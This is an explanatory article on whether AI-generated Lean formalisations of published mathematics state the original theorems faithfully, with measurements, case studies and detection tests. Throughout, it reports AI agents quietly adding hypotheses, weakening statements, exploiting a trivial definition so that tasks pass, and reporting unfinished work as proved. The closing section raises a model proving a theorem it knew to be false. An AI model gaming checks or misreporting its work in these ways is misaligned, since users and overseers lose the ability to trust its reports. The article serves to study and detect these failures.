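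A formal theorem can give a looser bound than the published one. Suppose a published theorem bounds the error of a method with step size h by Ch⁴, and the Lean theorem bounds it only by Ch. When h is below 1, the Lean bound follows from the published one. But halving the step divides the published bound by 16 and the Lean bound by only 2, and people use such a method because its error shrinks faster.

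A bound can also become looser when its constant is allowed to vary from case to case. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, give an example from Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where the constant c may depend on the packing. Scharf observed in 2017 that the intended statement has one constant for all packings. With Hales's version, c/r still goes to zero for any given packing as the ball grows, but there may be no single radius at which the bound is close to π/√18 for every packing.

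Some of the agents' changes made the theorems stronger. Theorem 406C states that two constants exist for which a certain error bound holds, and the Lean version gives formulas for both. The book states Theorem 523A, an identity, for three positive semidefinite matrices. The agents noticed that the identity holds without this assumption and dropped the assumption. Meek and colleagues write that the judge "correctly" marked the Lean version as divergent, which must be a slip, because a theorem with fewer hypotheses is stronger by their own rules.

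### What the model judges found

To find such cases, Meek and colleagues had language models answer the two questions under two protocols. In the direct protocol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the book's statement, the text before it, and the Lean statement without its proof. In the second, DeepSeek-V4-Pro translated the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical English without seeing the book, and gpt-oss-120b, a model from another company, compared this *back-translation* with the original. The judges were allowed to accept a hypothesis that the book makes in the surrounding text, and to treat several Lean theorems as one if together they cover the published theorem.

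They applied both protocols to their own project, OpenMath, and to the published output of two others, RepoProver and M2F. Gloeckle and colleagues used RepoProver to formalise a combinatorics textbook. M2F formalised chapters from textbooks on real and convex analysis.

| Project | Divergent in the direct protocol | Divergent after back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | 42% (40 of 95) | 40% |
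| M2F | 25% (463 of 1,864) | 26% |
| RepoProver | 18% (253 of 1,438) | 19% |

OpenMath's 95 statements seem to include most of the 12 with unfinished proofs, so the 42% isn't a share of the 84 finished ones. The direct judge accepted 55 statements, less than a third of the 175 in the book.

Two of the paper's authors checked 20 of the direct judge's verdicts on OpenMath. They agreed with it on all 10 statements it had accepted and on 8 of the 10 it had called divergent. In the other two, it had wrongly flagged a normal Mathlib convention. Butcher's Definition 142A, for example, calls a matrix stable if some constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition takes the constant M as an input, so the book's notion becomes "there is an M such that the matrix is power-bounded by M". The judge wrongly treated this input as an added hypothesis. The authors considered the definition faithful, though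 theorems that use it still have to put "there is an M" in the right place, as the Kepler example shows.

If the judge was wrong about a fifth of all the statements it called divergent, OpenMath's true divergence rate would be about a third. This is a rough estimate based on ten cases. The check covered only OpenMath, and the people who did it were judging their own project.

The two protocols agreed on 73% of OpenMath's statements, 75% of M2F's and 78% of RepoProver's. Meek and colleagues argue that this makes it less likely that the rates come from the quirks of one judge. But the protocols agree much better on how many statements are divergent than on which ones. Each rejected just under a fifth of RepoProver's statements, and two judges who rejected that many at random would already agree about 70% of the time. The published figures imply that only about 8% of RepoProver's statements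 failed both protocols, compared with about 27% of OpenMath's.

Unlike the other two figures, M2F's 25% mostly measures how often its code disagrees with its own comments. M2F's published output contains only Lean code, so for 1,834 of the 1,864 statements the judge compared the code with those comments. If M2F weakened a theorem and described the weaker version accurately in the comment, the judge would accept it.

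The audit behind RepoProver's 18% covered 1,438 statements, many of which were not among its 340 targets, so the figure doesn't directly contradict the report that it had proved every target. Gloeckle and colleagues had checked key statements by hand and were confident in the result overall, but acknowledged that some translations might be unfaithful.

Meek and colleagues suggest that OpenMath did worse than RepoProver because Mathlib covers less of OpenMath's subject. That is plausible, since agents that have to invent their own definitions have more chances to get something wrong. But the projects also used different models and review processes, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

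One rule in the judges' instructions may hide some weakening. If several Lean theorems faithfully cover only some of the published cases, the rule gives them the same score as a stronger theorem, and that score counts as acceptable. Taken literally, the rule would have let the seven theorems for 550A pass, but the judge rejected them. The judge called four OpenMath statements stronger, but the paper describes only two of them as sound generalisations.

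### The hypotheses that Brett Saiki noticed

Brett Saiki, who studies programming languages at the University of Washington, used Claude Opus 4.7 to formalise a paper he had already submitted to a conference. He describes the process in *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a UW PLSE blog post from May 2026.

The paper is about how computers round numbers. Rounding twice can give a different answer from rounding once. If halves round up, 0.46 becomes 0.5 to one decimal place, and 0.5 then becomes 1, but rounding 0.46 directly to a whole number gives 0. A rule called *rounding to odd* can prevent this. When a number lies between two values that the computer can represent, the rule picks the one whose last binary digit is 1. Saiki's paper had eight theorems, two about when one number format contains another and six about double rounding.

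In less than an hour, the agent proved the two theorems about formats, one with a small change, and a couple about double rounding. After some prompting, it proved three more. But when Saiki double-checked the work, he found that the agent had added hypotheses that weren't in his paper. He interrupted it and asked whether it could remove them.

The agent tried to derive the extra hypotheses from the original ones. It got stuck several times, went back to the last working version, and asked Saiki whether he really wanted it to continue. Eventually it gave up. Saiki suggested a different lemma, and after a while the agent found a counterexample.

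The counterexample was correct, given how the agent had interpreted the definitions. Saiki realised that his paper didn't fully specify rounding to odd, and that the agent had filled in some corner cases wrongly. He and a coauthor completed the definition and excluded one number format. The agent went back to the same lemmas and found another counterexample, this time for formats with a precision of one digit. At that precision, 1, 2 and 4 all have the same single significant binary digit, 1, so the rule doesn't determine whether to round to 1 or 2. The theorem did need an extra hypothesis, though a weaker one than the agent had first inserted.

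After half a workday and nearly 2,000 lines of Lean, the agent had proved four of the eight theorems as intended and one with a slight modification. Two still had extra hypotheses, and one had no proof. Saiki kept telling the agent to remove the hypotheses. Removing them from the first theorem took hours, and the second then mostly required copying. The last theorem took longest. The whole job took nearly two workdays and produced more than 5,000 lines.

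Some of the agent's hypotheses had therefore been shortcuts, which it could remove with more work, while others had hidden real gaps in the paper. Readers can't tell the two kinds apart from the statements alone. Likewise, the extra bound in Theorem 514A may be unnecessary, or Butcher's theorem may need a condition that the book leaves out. The judges would call the formal version "divergent" in either case. To find out, someone has to ask the agent to remove the hypothesis, as Saiki did, and then be able to tell whether a counterexample comes from a mistake in the paper or in the agent's definitions.

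## How can a theorem be true and say nothing?

The agents that replaced Butcher's Theorem 550A with seven special cases still proved something about matrices of seven sizes. Some formal theorems have no mathematical content, even though Lean accepts their proofs and their statements look like the published ones. This happens when no object can meet the theorem's conditions, or when a term in the statement doesn't have its usual meaning.

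### Conditions that nothing can meet

In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepts this theorem:

```
theorem two_plus_two (x : ℤ) (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : 0 < x) : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  omega
```

The tactic `omega`, which does arithmetic with whole numbers, derives a contradiction from `h1` and `h2`, and a contradiction is enough to prove any conclusion. The theorem is that 2 + 2 = 5 whenever x is an integer that is both negative and positive. No such integer exists, so the theorem is true but nobody can apply it. Mathematicians call such a statement *vacuous*.

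In real code, the contradiction can be much harder to spot. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe one from an earlier version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. The problem is about an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N. For example, the word that repeats "aab" forever has minimal period 3. The Lean version expressed minimality as a hypothesis that no natural number smaller than N is a period of the word. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and shifting a word by zero letters never changes it, so zero counts as a period of every word. No word meets the condition, so a model can prove the theorem in a few lines without solving the problem. Later versions have a corrected statement.

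Another benchmark problem takes increasing numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ and sets aₙ₊₁ = a₁ so that a formula can wrap around. The Lean version required the whole list, including aₙ₊₁, to increase, and also required aₙ₊₁ to equal a₁. No list with more than one entry can satisfy both conditions.

Translating the code back into English may not reveal that a theorem's assumptions contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a formalisation of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard online reference. For an entry on the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions that appear in optics, a model judge rated the back-translation faithful. A later review of the proof found that the theorem assumed both that a list of zeros was complete and that it was ordered in a certain way, and that these assumptions contradicted each other. Each assumption may look reasonable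 in English, and a judge that compares the translation with the source may not check whether both can hold at once.

A claim about every member of an empty collection is vacuously true, because there are no members that could make it false. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions that forbid agents from making a goal true in this way. They tell agents to leave a hard statement unproved instead, because "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem" (`sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof).

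Contradictory hypotheses don't show up in the output of `#print axioms`, which leaves out all hypotheses.

Impossible conditions can also go unnoticed inside a definition. *The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, October 2026) proves that, up to that dimension, the only positive quaternionic Kähler manifolds, a family of curved spaces, are the known examples, called *Wolf spaces*. As an extra check, the mathematicians partially formalised the work in Lean. They warn that the definitions in the formalisation might be impossible to satisfy, in which case the formal theorem would apply to no manifold. Classification theorems are especially prone to this problem, because "every space of this kind is on our list" is trivially true if there are no spaces of this kind. They plan to test the definitions by constructing the Wolf spaces in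 Lean and showing that they satisfy them.

It is hard to say how common vacuous statements are. Of the 398 certified defects that Ammanamanchi and colleagues found in Lean benchmarks, 199 are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench, and 79 are counterexamples, which show that a statement is false. The remaining defects, roughly 120, include vacuous theorems and all other kinds, and some of these are the same problem in different versions of a benchmark.

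Programs found these defects. To detect a vacuous theorem, the checker tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses with standard tactics such as `omega`. To find a counterexample, it tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. The checker would probably miss a contradiction that takes real mathematics to derive, as the one about the Fresnel zeros may. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many vacuous statements remain.

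### Definitions without content

A whole number is *congruent* if it is the area of a right triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. The triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 has area 6, so 6 is congruent. Fermat proved that 1 is not. A faithful Lean definition could look like this:

```
def CongruentNumber (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∃ a b c : ℚ, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ a^2 + b^2 = c^2 ∧ a * b / 2 = n
```

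*Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a system that formalises papers automatically, and one of the files it produced contained this instead:

```
def CongruentNumber := True
```

`True` is a statement that always holds. The file compiled, and it passed a check that rejected files without any definitions or theorems. After Porto strengthened the check, the system wrote a correct definition for the same paper but left out the theorem. Later files put a `sorry` inside a definition or proved only one direction of an equivalence.

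An agent could keep the input `n` but still define the property as `True`. It could then prove in one line that 6, or any other number, is congruent. Someone who reads only the theorem would see the right name and number. The axiom list would show nothing suspicious, because the definition adds no axioms and the proof is complete under that definition.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a case study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues of a *swarm*, a large group of agents that work together, in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. The paper doesn't describe the shortcut or say who caught it, but the case study has "whistleblowing" in its title, which suggests that some agents reported others. The figure comes from one swarm and shouldn't be read as a general rate.

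A statement can also lose its content when a trivial object satisfies it. One problem in ProofNet is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup whose size is a power of p.) The Lean version left out the requirement that p is a prime dividing 312, so one can choose p = 1. Every power of 1 is 1, so the subgroup has only one element, which makes it normal. The same argument works for a finite group of any size.

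Lu and colleagues list a similar trick among the defects that Lean's checks do not catch. An agent that must show that some object exists on some space can choose a degenerate space, where the claim is easy to prove.

### Goldbach's conjecture with a minus sign

Even Lean's own definitions can mislead a reader. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 4 December 2026) contains a deliberately misleading theorem that exploits how subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero.

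Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. From 6 onwards, one can require both primes to be odd. A faithful formal version would say that there are primes p and q with p + q = n. Karazoupis instead required p + q − n to be zero, which looks like the same equation with n moved to the other side. Here is a simplified version:

```
theorem goldbach_minus (n : ℕ) (hn : 6 ≤ n) (heven : Even n) :
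    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

The last line gives 3 and 3 as the two primes, whatever n is. The two calls to `norm_num` prove that 3 is prime, and `omega` proves that 3 + 3 − n = 0 from the hypothesis that n is at least 6.

| n | 3 + 3 − n in ordinary arithmetic | 3 + 3 − n in Lean's natural numbers | Is 3 + 3 equal to n? |
|---|---|---|---|
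| 6 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 8 | −2 | 0 | no |
| 20 | −14 | 0 | no |

For n = 20, a correct answer would be 3 and 17, or 7 and 13. But the equation in Lean holds whenever p + q is *at most* n, so proving the theorem requires only two primes whose sum is no larger than n.

Karazoupis submitted his version to Comparator Live, which runs Comparator, a tool for comparing a proof with a trusted reference statement. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true and the proof uses no placeholder or extra axiom. Comparator can't expose the problem if the reference statement contains the same misleading equation, but simple arithmetic can. Karazoupis checked the pair (3, 3) against 999,998 even numbers, and it gave the correct sum only for 6.

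This example was staged, and anyone who knows Lean well would be suspicious of the minus sign. But the same convention also causes accidental errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers flagged 796 subtractions of natural numbers that might stop at zero, though many warnings are duplicates or harmless.

One of the genuine errors is in FormalMath, a benchmark with 5,560 problems. The problem compares the set of numbers of the form a² + 1 with the set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The correct answer is that the second set contains the first. For b = 1 the second formula should give 2, but Lean computes 1 − 4 as 0 and then adds 5. With Lean's subtraction the formula never gives less than 5, so the second set is missing 2, which is in the first set because 1² + 1 = 2. The convention turned a true claim into a false one, so the formal statement,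 unlike the Goldbach version, has no proof.

### One bad definition can empty a whole project

*A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (Miller, 2026) describes an accidental case that was hard to see. Miller, a mathematician, directed Claude Code to formalise a derivation of the Vlasov equation, which describes how a very large number of interacting particles move on average. Claude Code ran first on Claude Opus 4.7 and then on 4.8.

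The project needed a definition of a *weak solution*. A function is a weak solution if the equation holds after being multiplied by any *test function* and integrated, even if it doesn't hold at every point. The test functions should be smooth and equal to zero outside some bounded region. Many functions meet these conditions, and together they determine the solution.

The first Lean version used the symbol `⊤` for "smooth". It once meant that in Mathlib, but in the Mathlib version Miller used, it meant *analytic*, a much stronger condition. If an analytic function on this space is zero throughout some region, however small, it is zero everywhere, so the only analytic function that vanishes outside a bounded region is the zero function. With zero as the only test function, the equation reduces to 0 = 0, and anything counts as a weak solution.

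One of the project's first theorems states that particles moving by Newton's laws give an exact weak solution. The faulty definition made this trivially true, but the project still compiled and the axiom list showed no problems. Miller caught the error by reading the definition of the test functions, using `#check`, a command that displays the type of an expression. The check took thirty seconds, and the correction changed the code in twelve places. Miller calls the error "ours" and does not blame the agent.

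Such errors do more damage over time because later definitions and theorems build on earlier ones. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) reports that, in early experiments with strong agents, a single unfaithful definition often undermined every main theorem of a paper. Unlike a placeholder, a bad definition leaves no `sorryAx` in the axiom lists of the theorems that depend on it, and the text of those theorems can be exactly right.

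A bad definition doesn't make every theorem easier, though. If every number counts as congruent, "6 is congruent" becomes trivial, but "every congruent number is positive" becomes false, because 0 is now congruent. Likewise, Miller's project later proved that, under certain conditions, weak solutions move along the paths of particles. If anything had still counted as a weak solution, that theorem would almost certainly have been false, and the agent would have got stuck. A definition that everything satisfies is therefore most likely to survive in a project that proves objects have the property but never uses it to prove anything else.

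### Tests that a reader can apply

The simplest test is to prove that at least one object satisfies all of the theorem's hypotheses. Trying this on the CombiBench problem with the word that repeats "aab" would have failed at period zero. The example should be the kind of object the source is about, because a trivial object may satisfy hypotheses that exclude every interesting one.

An example alone isn't enough, since everything satisfies a definition that says `True`. A reader should also prove that a known non-example fails. The two tests catch opposite errors:

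| Definition of "n is congruent" | Can one prove that 6 is congruent? | Can one prove that 1 is not? |
|---|---|---|
| The faithful one | yes | yes |
| Always true | yes | no |
| Contradictory conditions | no | yes |
| n is at least 5 | yes | yes |

The definition in the last row passes both tests, but it is wrong because it includes 8, which is not congruent. More examples help, but they can't prove that a definition is right. Good non-examples can also take a lot of work to prove. Proving that 0 is not congruent is easy, but a definition that said only "n is positive" would pass that test. Ruling out 1 requires Fermat's argument.

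After the error with the Fresnel zeros, Mei and Douglas wrote a program that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless statement, one that Lean can't prove or simplify, and checks whether the old proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. The program would flag `two_plus_two`. But it would miss a theorem with the same contradictory hypotheses that said 2 + 2 = 4 and was proved by calculating the sum, because that proof would break when the conclusion changed.

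A related test is to keep the hypotheses and try to prove the opposite conclusion. If both versions have proofs, no object meets the hypotheses. The pipeline in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* runs a similar test when its agents get stuck, but it tries to prove the negation of the whole statement. That can expose a false statement but not a vacuous one, because a vacuous statement is true.

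Readers can also apply a theorem to a specific case. After Miller removed the requirement that a constant L be below 1, he applied the theorem with L = 2 and confirmed that Lean accepted it. Putting numbers into a formula often helps too, as with n = 20 in the Goldbach example. Mei and Douglas have a program that does this for many points at once, though it can miss an error that affects only a few isolated points.

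Finally, one can delete a condition and see what changes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* does this with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released in November 2026. The formal statement also says where a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, can equal zero. One of its conditions restricts the claim to points whose real part is strictly greater than 0. This condition is needed because allowing a real part of exactly 0 would let in zeros that break the claimed pattern, making the statement false.

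The proof of `goldbach_minus`, by contrast, still compiles without the hypothesis that n is even. The theorem then also covers n = 11, even though 11 is not the sum of two primes.

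## How often does compiled code miss the published claim?

Several research groups tried in 2026 to measure how often AI-generated Lean code that compiles also states the published theorem. Their figures for the share of faithful translations range from 11% to 96%, even for agents built on strong models. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in what they tested and how they counted.

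### 227 textbook statements

Zhang and colleagues, whose agent mistranslated the theorem about logarithms, published one of the most carefully checked measurements of how often compiled code misses the published claim in June 2026. They took 227 statements from four open textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. Each system had to translate a statement into Lean and leave the proof as `sorry`, so the experiment tests only translation.

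The textbooks contain no Lean code to compare with, and a theorem can have several good translations. The researchers therefore accepted a translation if it compiled and two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Seven of the systems had one attempt and no tools. The eighth was an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could request drafts from a specialised translation model, search for definitions, and read Lean's error messages.

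| System | Statements | Compiled | Accepted | Accepted share of compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | 227 | 198 | 131 | 66% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 227 | 65 | 62 | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 227 | 54 | 45 | 83% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 217 | 44 | 30 | 68% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 217 | 73 | 27 | 37% |
| Herald | 227 | 49 | 23 | 47% |
| Goedel-Prover | 227 | 47 | 14 | 30% |
| Kimina-Prover | 217 | 24 | 10 | 42% |

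The agent had the highest acceptance rate, 58%, but also the widest gap between its compilation and acceptance rates, at 29.5 percentage points, or 67 statements. Because the gap is a share of all statements, it is small for any system whose code rarely compiles. Goedel-Prover's gap is 14.5 points, but the judges rejected 70% of what it compiled, compared with 34% for the agent. The last column is more useful for someone who already has code that compiles.

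Model judges make mistakes, so three people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, reviewed all 67 rejected translations without seeing the judges' grades. By majority vote, they judged 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. Another reviewer read a sample of 70 accepted translations and found 3 unfaithful. These checks suggest that about 30% of the agent's compiled translations were unfaithful.

One of the 54 confirmed errors is about matrices. The textbook asks for a proof that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's version, slightly simplified, was:

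```
theorem one_mem (n : ℕ) (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (hne : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A B, A ∈ G → B ∈ G → A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A, A ∈ G → A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
    1 ∈ G := by
  sorry
```

The textbook implicitly assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse. But Mathlib defines `A⁻¹` for every square matrix, and sets it to the zero matrix when A isn't invertible. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the hypotheses but doesn't contain the identity, so the formal statement is false. Although the statement is short, opinions differed on how faithful the translation was. The three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2 points, and the two judges gave it 6 and 10.

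### Does fixing compiler errors change the meaning?

To find out which tools caused the errors, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with every combination of its three kinds of tools. Lean's error messages made by far the biggest difference. On their own, they raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203, the number accepted from 45 to 127, and the number that compiled but failed the judges' test from 9 to 76.

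The researchers attribute these mismatches to the agent repairing code until it compiles, which can change what the statement says. The agent learns from an error message that Lean can't process a line, but not what the line should mean. Replacing a difficult condition with a simpler one also removes the error. The agent was instructed to check the meaning before finishing, but the program around it didn't enforce this, and a run ended as soon as Lean first reported success.

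The case studies in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* fit this explanation. In them, compiler feedback mainly helped agents fix syntax and find the right library theorems. Results improved most when experts specified the intended assumptions and representations in advance.

But the first draft may already have been wrong, in which case the repairs only made it compile. Without feedback, it would have failed to compile and would never have counted towards the gap. When the agent got feedback, 90 statements gained an accepted translation and only 8 lost one. With feedback, the judges accepted 83% of translations from runs of one or two steps but only 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Difficult statements also need more steps, so this drop doesn't establish that long repairs made the translations worse.

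Han and colleagues saw a somewhat different pattern on their 178 harder problems. Adding Numina-Lean-Agent's search and compilation tools to Claude Code with Opus 4.8 raised the number of compiled formalisations from 36 to 110 and the number of faithful ones from 5 to 20. The number that compiled but were wrong therefore rose from 31 to 90, but the faithful share of compiled code also rose slightly, from 14% to 18%. So better tools don't always make compiled code less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues added search tools to an agent that could already read Lean's error messages, the number of translations that compiled but failed the judges' test fell from 76 to 57.

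### Newer models and an older judge

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, allowing one attempt and no tools. The models' translations compiled for 94% and 96% of the statements, respectively. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted 83% for each model. It had accepted only 21% of its own one-shot translations.

That leaves gaps of 11 and 13 points, but most of this doesn't seem to come from translation errors by the models. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 and then GPT-6.1 Sol review all 54 rejected translations. The final verdict was that only 4 contained translation errors. In the other 50, the judge was wrong, the textbook's statement was defective, or both. In all, 18 of the 227 statements have such defects, a milder version of the problem Ammanamanchi and colleagues found in formal benchmarks.

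One textbook claims that two continuous functions from a space X to a space Y are equal if they agree on a dense subset and X is Hausdorff, meaning that any two of its points can be separated. The condition should be on Y. Both models copied the error, as a faithful translation would. GPT-5.2 gave Opus's version 10 points but gave GPT-6 Astra's 4, citing the misplaced condition.

If the models improve and the judge doesn't, most of the measured gap will eventually be false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30 out of 100 translations are bad, it will reject 27 bad ones and 7 good ones, so most of its rejections are right. If only one is bad, it will reject about 10 good ones and at most one bad one.

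The true error rates of the two newer models are unknown because the researchers didn't review the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Opus 5.5 also reviewed some of its own work. On rejections that people had labelled, the same kind of review missed about one error in six. The textbooks are on GitHub, so the statements may have been in both models' training data.

### Rivin's test of Aristotle

Igor Rivin's *From 67% to 97%* (2026) tested Harmonic's theorem prover Aristotle on 823 problems from Pólya and Szegő's *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*. Aristotle had to write both the statement and the proof. For 97.6% of the problems, it produced a complete proof that compiled, but only 67.3% of the formalisations were semantically correct. With Rivin's own pipeline, in which several agents reconcile their versions, 97.4% were semantically correct.

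Rivin doesn't explain in this post how he decided which formalisations were correct. Three days earlier, in *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark* (2026), he named Claude Opus 4.6 as the arbiter for 317 problems from the same book, so a model probably graded the larger test too. He mentions no human check of the verdicts, and he was comparing other systems with his own, so the 97.4% needs independent confirmation more than the 67.3% does.

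His examples also show two different kinds of failure. One problem is to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number in exactly one way, using both pans. (To weigh 5, one puts 3 and 1 next to the object and 9 on the other side.) Aristotle proved that there is a way but not that there is only one. In the other two examples, the code contains helper lemmas but never states the main theorem. A missing uniqueness claim is easier to overlook than a missing theorem.

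*From 2.8% to 100%* (2026), posted on Rivin's website in January, had reported "100% verification success" for Aristotle on 80 formalisations from the same book. Success meant that Lean accepted the proof. The announcement presented Aristotle's automatic correction of formalisation errors as an advantage, but a prover that is allowed to correct a statement can also change its meaning.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

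Here are the main measurements side by side. The percentages are shares of all tasks, including those where nothing compiled.

| Source | Material | System | Compiled | Faithful | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivin, March | 823 analysis problems | Aristotle | 98% | 67% | probably Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, June | 227 textbook statements | GPT-5.2 agent | 87% | 58% | two models, with human checks |
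| Han and colleagues, August | 178 postgraduate and research problems | Claude Code, Opus 4.8, with Numina | 62% | 11% | Lean, using trusted statements |
| Jana and colleagues, October | 771 research-level theorems | Claude Code, Opus 5 | 92% | 42% | two models |
| *Turing Agent*, November | 143 statements from theoretical computer science | Turing Agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99% | 62% | GPT-6.1 Sol |
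| *Paper2Lean*, November | 494 items from 20 papers | Paper2Lean, GPT-5.6-Terra | 100% | 96% | four experts |

An average of the last numerical column would mean very little, because Aristotle alone has three quite different scores. Rivin's figure is 67%. On 59 of the textbook statements, human reviewers for Zhang and colleagues judged 47 of Aristotle's translations faithful, or 80%. On the theorems that Jana and colleagues collected, mostly from the library of the older proof assistant Mizar, Aristotle scored 18%, even with four attempts at each.

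The gap between compiled and faithful statements varies partly because Mathlib covers some subjects much better than others. Han and colleagues also tested 16 models on ProofNet, whose undergraduate problems need no new definitions, and the average gap was only 2.1 points. Their own problems need an average of 4.5 auxiliary definitions or lemmas, and an agent can get any of these wrong. *Paper2Lean* avoided part of this difficulty by first building a shared library of the background theory that its papers use.

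The measured rate also depends on the grader. In *Sage* (2026), an automated faithfulness check agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 71% of 45 deliberately difficult cases. Han and colleagues tried a panel of three models that was too strict, accepting only 9% of the formalisations that experts considered faithful. Models can also be overconfident. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, GPT-6 Astra identified only 28% of the cases where missing context made faithfulness impossible to judge.

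Researchers also differ in how they grade incomplete translations. Han and colleagues require a formal theorem to include every conclusion of the original. With partial credit, the 11% in the table rises to 18%. Rivin counted the weighing theorem as wrong because it omitted uniqueness, and Meek and colleagues counted partial coverage as divergence. A more lenient grader would have given these systems higher scores.

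Finally, the error rate depends on whether one counts items or papers. The 494 items in *Paper2Lean* include definitions and minor lemmas as well as main theorems. The 21 unfaithful items were spread over seven of the 20 papers, so only 13 papers (65%) had no known error. In the worst paper, a quarter of the items were unfaithful.

One of those 21 items comes from a remark in a 2015 paper, which claims that the path of a certain dynamical system converges in a strong sense if a function has the Kadec–Klee property. The Lean theorem both assumes and concludes that the function has this property, so its whole proof is `id`, which returns the hypothesis unchanged. The system's semantic checker passed the theorem, perhaps because the remark begins "By a similar argument" and doesn't repeat the context.

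*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research problems on algorithms, likewise describes its results and those of *Beyond the Library* as "complementary rather than directly comparable", because the tasks, libraries, rules about axioms and amount of human checking all differed. Its pipeline kept 221 of 398 formal statements after compilation and automated checks, while experts approved the formalisations of all seven papers in *Beyond the Library*.

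### Are newer models better?

Measuring a trend requires a fixed benchmark and grading method. Jana and colleagues ran two versions of two coding agents on their 771 theorems, none of which has a public Lean version. Each agent had four attempts per theorem, and a theorem counted if at least one succeeded. For the last column, the proof could still contain `sorry`.

| Agent and model | Compiled | Compiled and faithful |
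|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 93.3% | 18.0% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 70.3% | 23.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 97.0% | 34.6% |

Both agents became more faithful with the newer model, and the textbook statements show the same trend. But the gap between the compilation and faithfulness rates narrowed for Claude Code and widened for Codex. It widened because almost everything Codex wrote now compiled, so the gap is a poor measure of progress. For research-level work, compiling is also becoming a weaker sign that a theorem is right, because nearly everything the best agents write now compiles.

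The software around the model can matter as much as the model. When the researchers added their own system, AIProver, to Claude Code with Opus 5, the faithful share rose from 41.9% to 79.8%, which still left about one theorem in five without a faithful version after four attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored more than twice as high in *Turing Agent* as in Claude Code. In both cases, the system's builders reported the gain, and models did the grading.

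Human experts also make mistakes when they formalise theorems. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote and reviewed formal statements for 50 papers from a leading mathematics journal. Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra then checked their work and found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalisations, which the team confirmed and fixed. In 7 other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

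Statements also seem to need correction more often than proofs. Experts revising AI-generated material for *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, had to change 31% of the formal theorem statements and 15% of the formal proofs.

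## Why do agents report success on unfinished work?

Saiki double-checked his agent's code and found the hypotheses it had added. When the code is thousands of lines long, many users will read only the agent's final message, so it matters whether that message is accurate.

An agent might deliver the version of `four_primes` that takes Helfgott's theorem as a hypothesis and report that the result is "fully proved". It may have noted in its reasoning that it had no proof of Helfgott's theorem, then left this out of its report. Or it may have honestly misread the source and taken the theorem for part of a definition. The user gets the same code and message in both cases.

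A gap in the code, the agent's knowledge of the gap, and what the agent writes about it in comments, documentation and messages each need separate evidence. Here, an agent "knows" about a gap if the information is in its reasoning or its tool results. Such knowledge doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

### A proof of a theorem the model knew to be false

One clear case of a known gap dates from May 2025. In *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*, a report on how the two models behaved in tests, Anthropic printed some of Claude Opus 4's reasoning from a training task. The company had accidentally asked the model to prove a false theorem in Lean. The theorem was that all real numbers x, y and z satisfy

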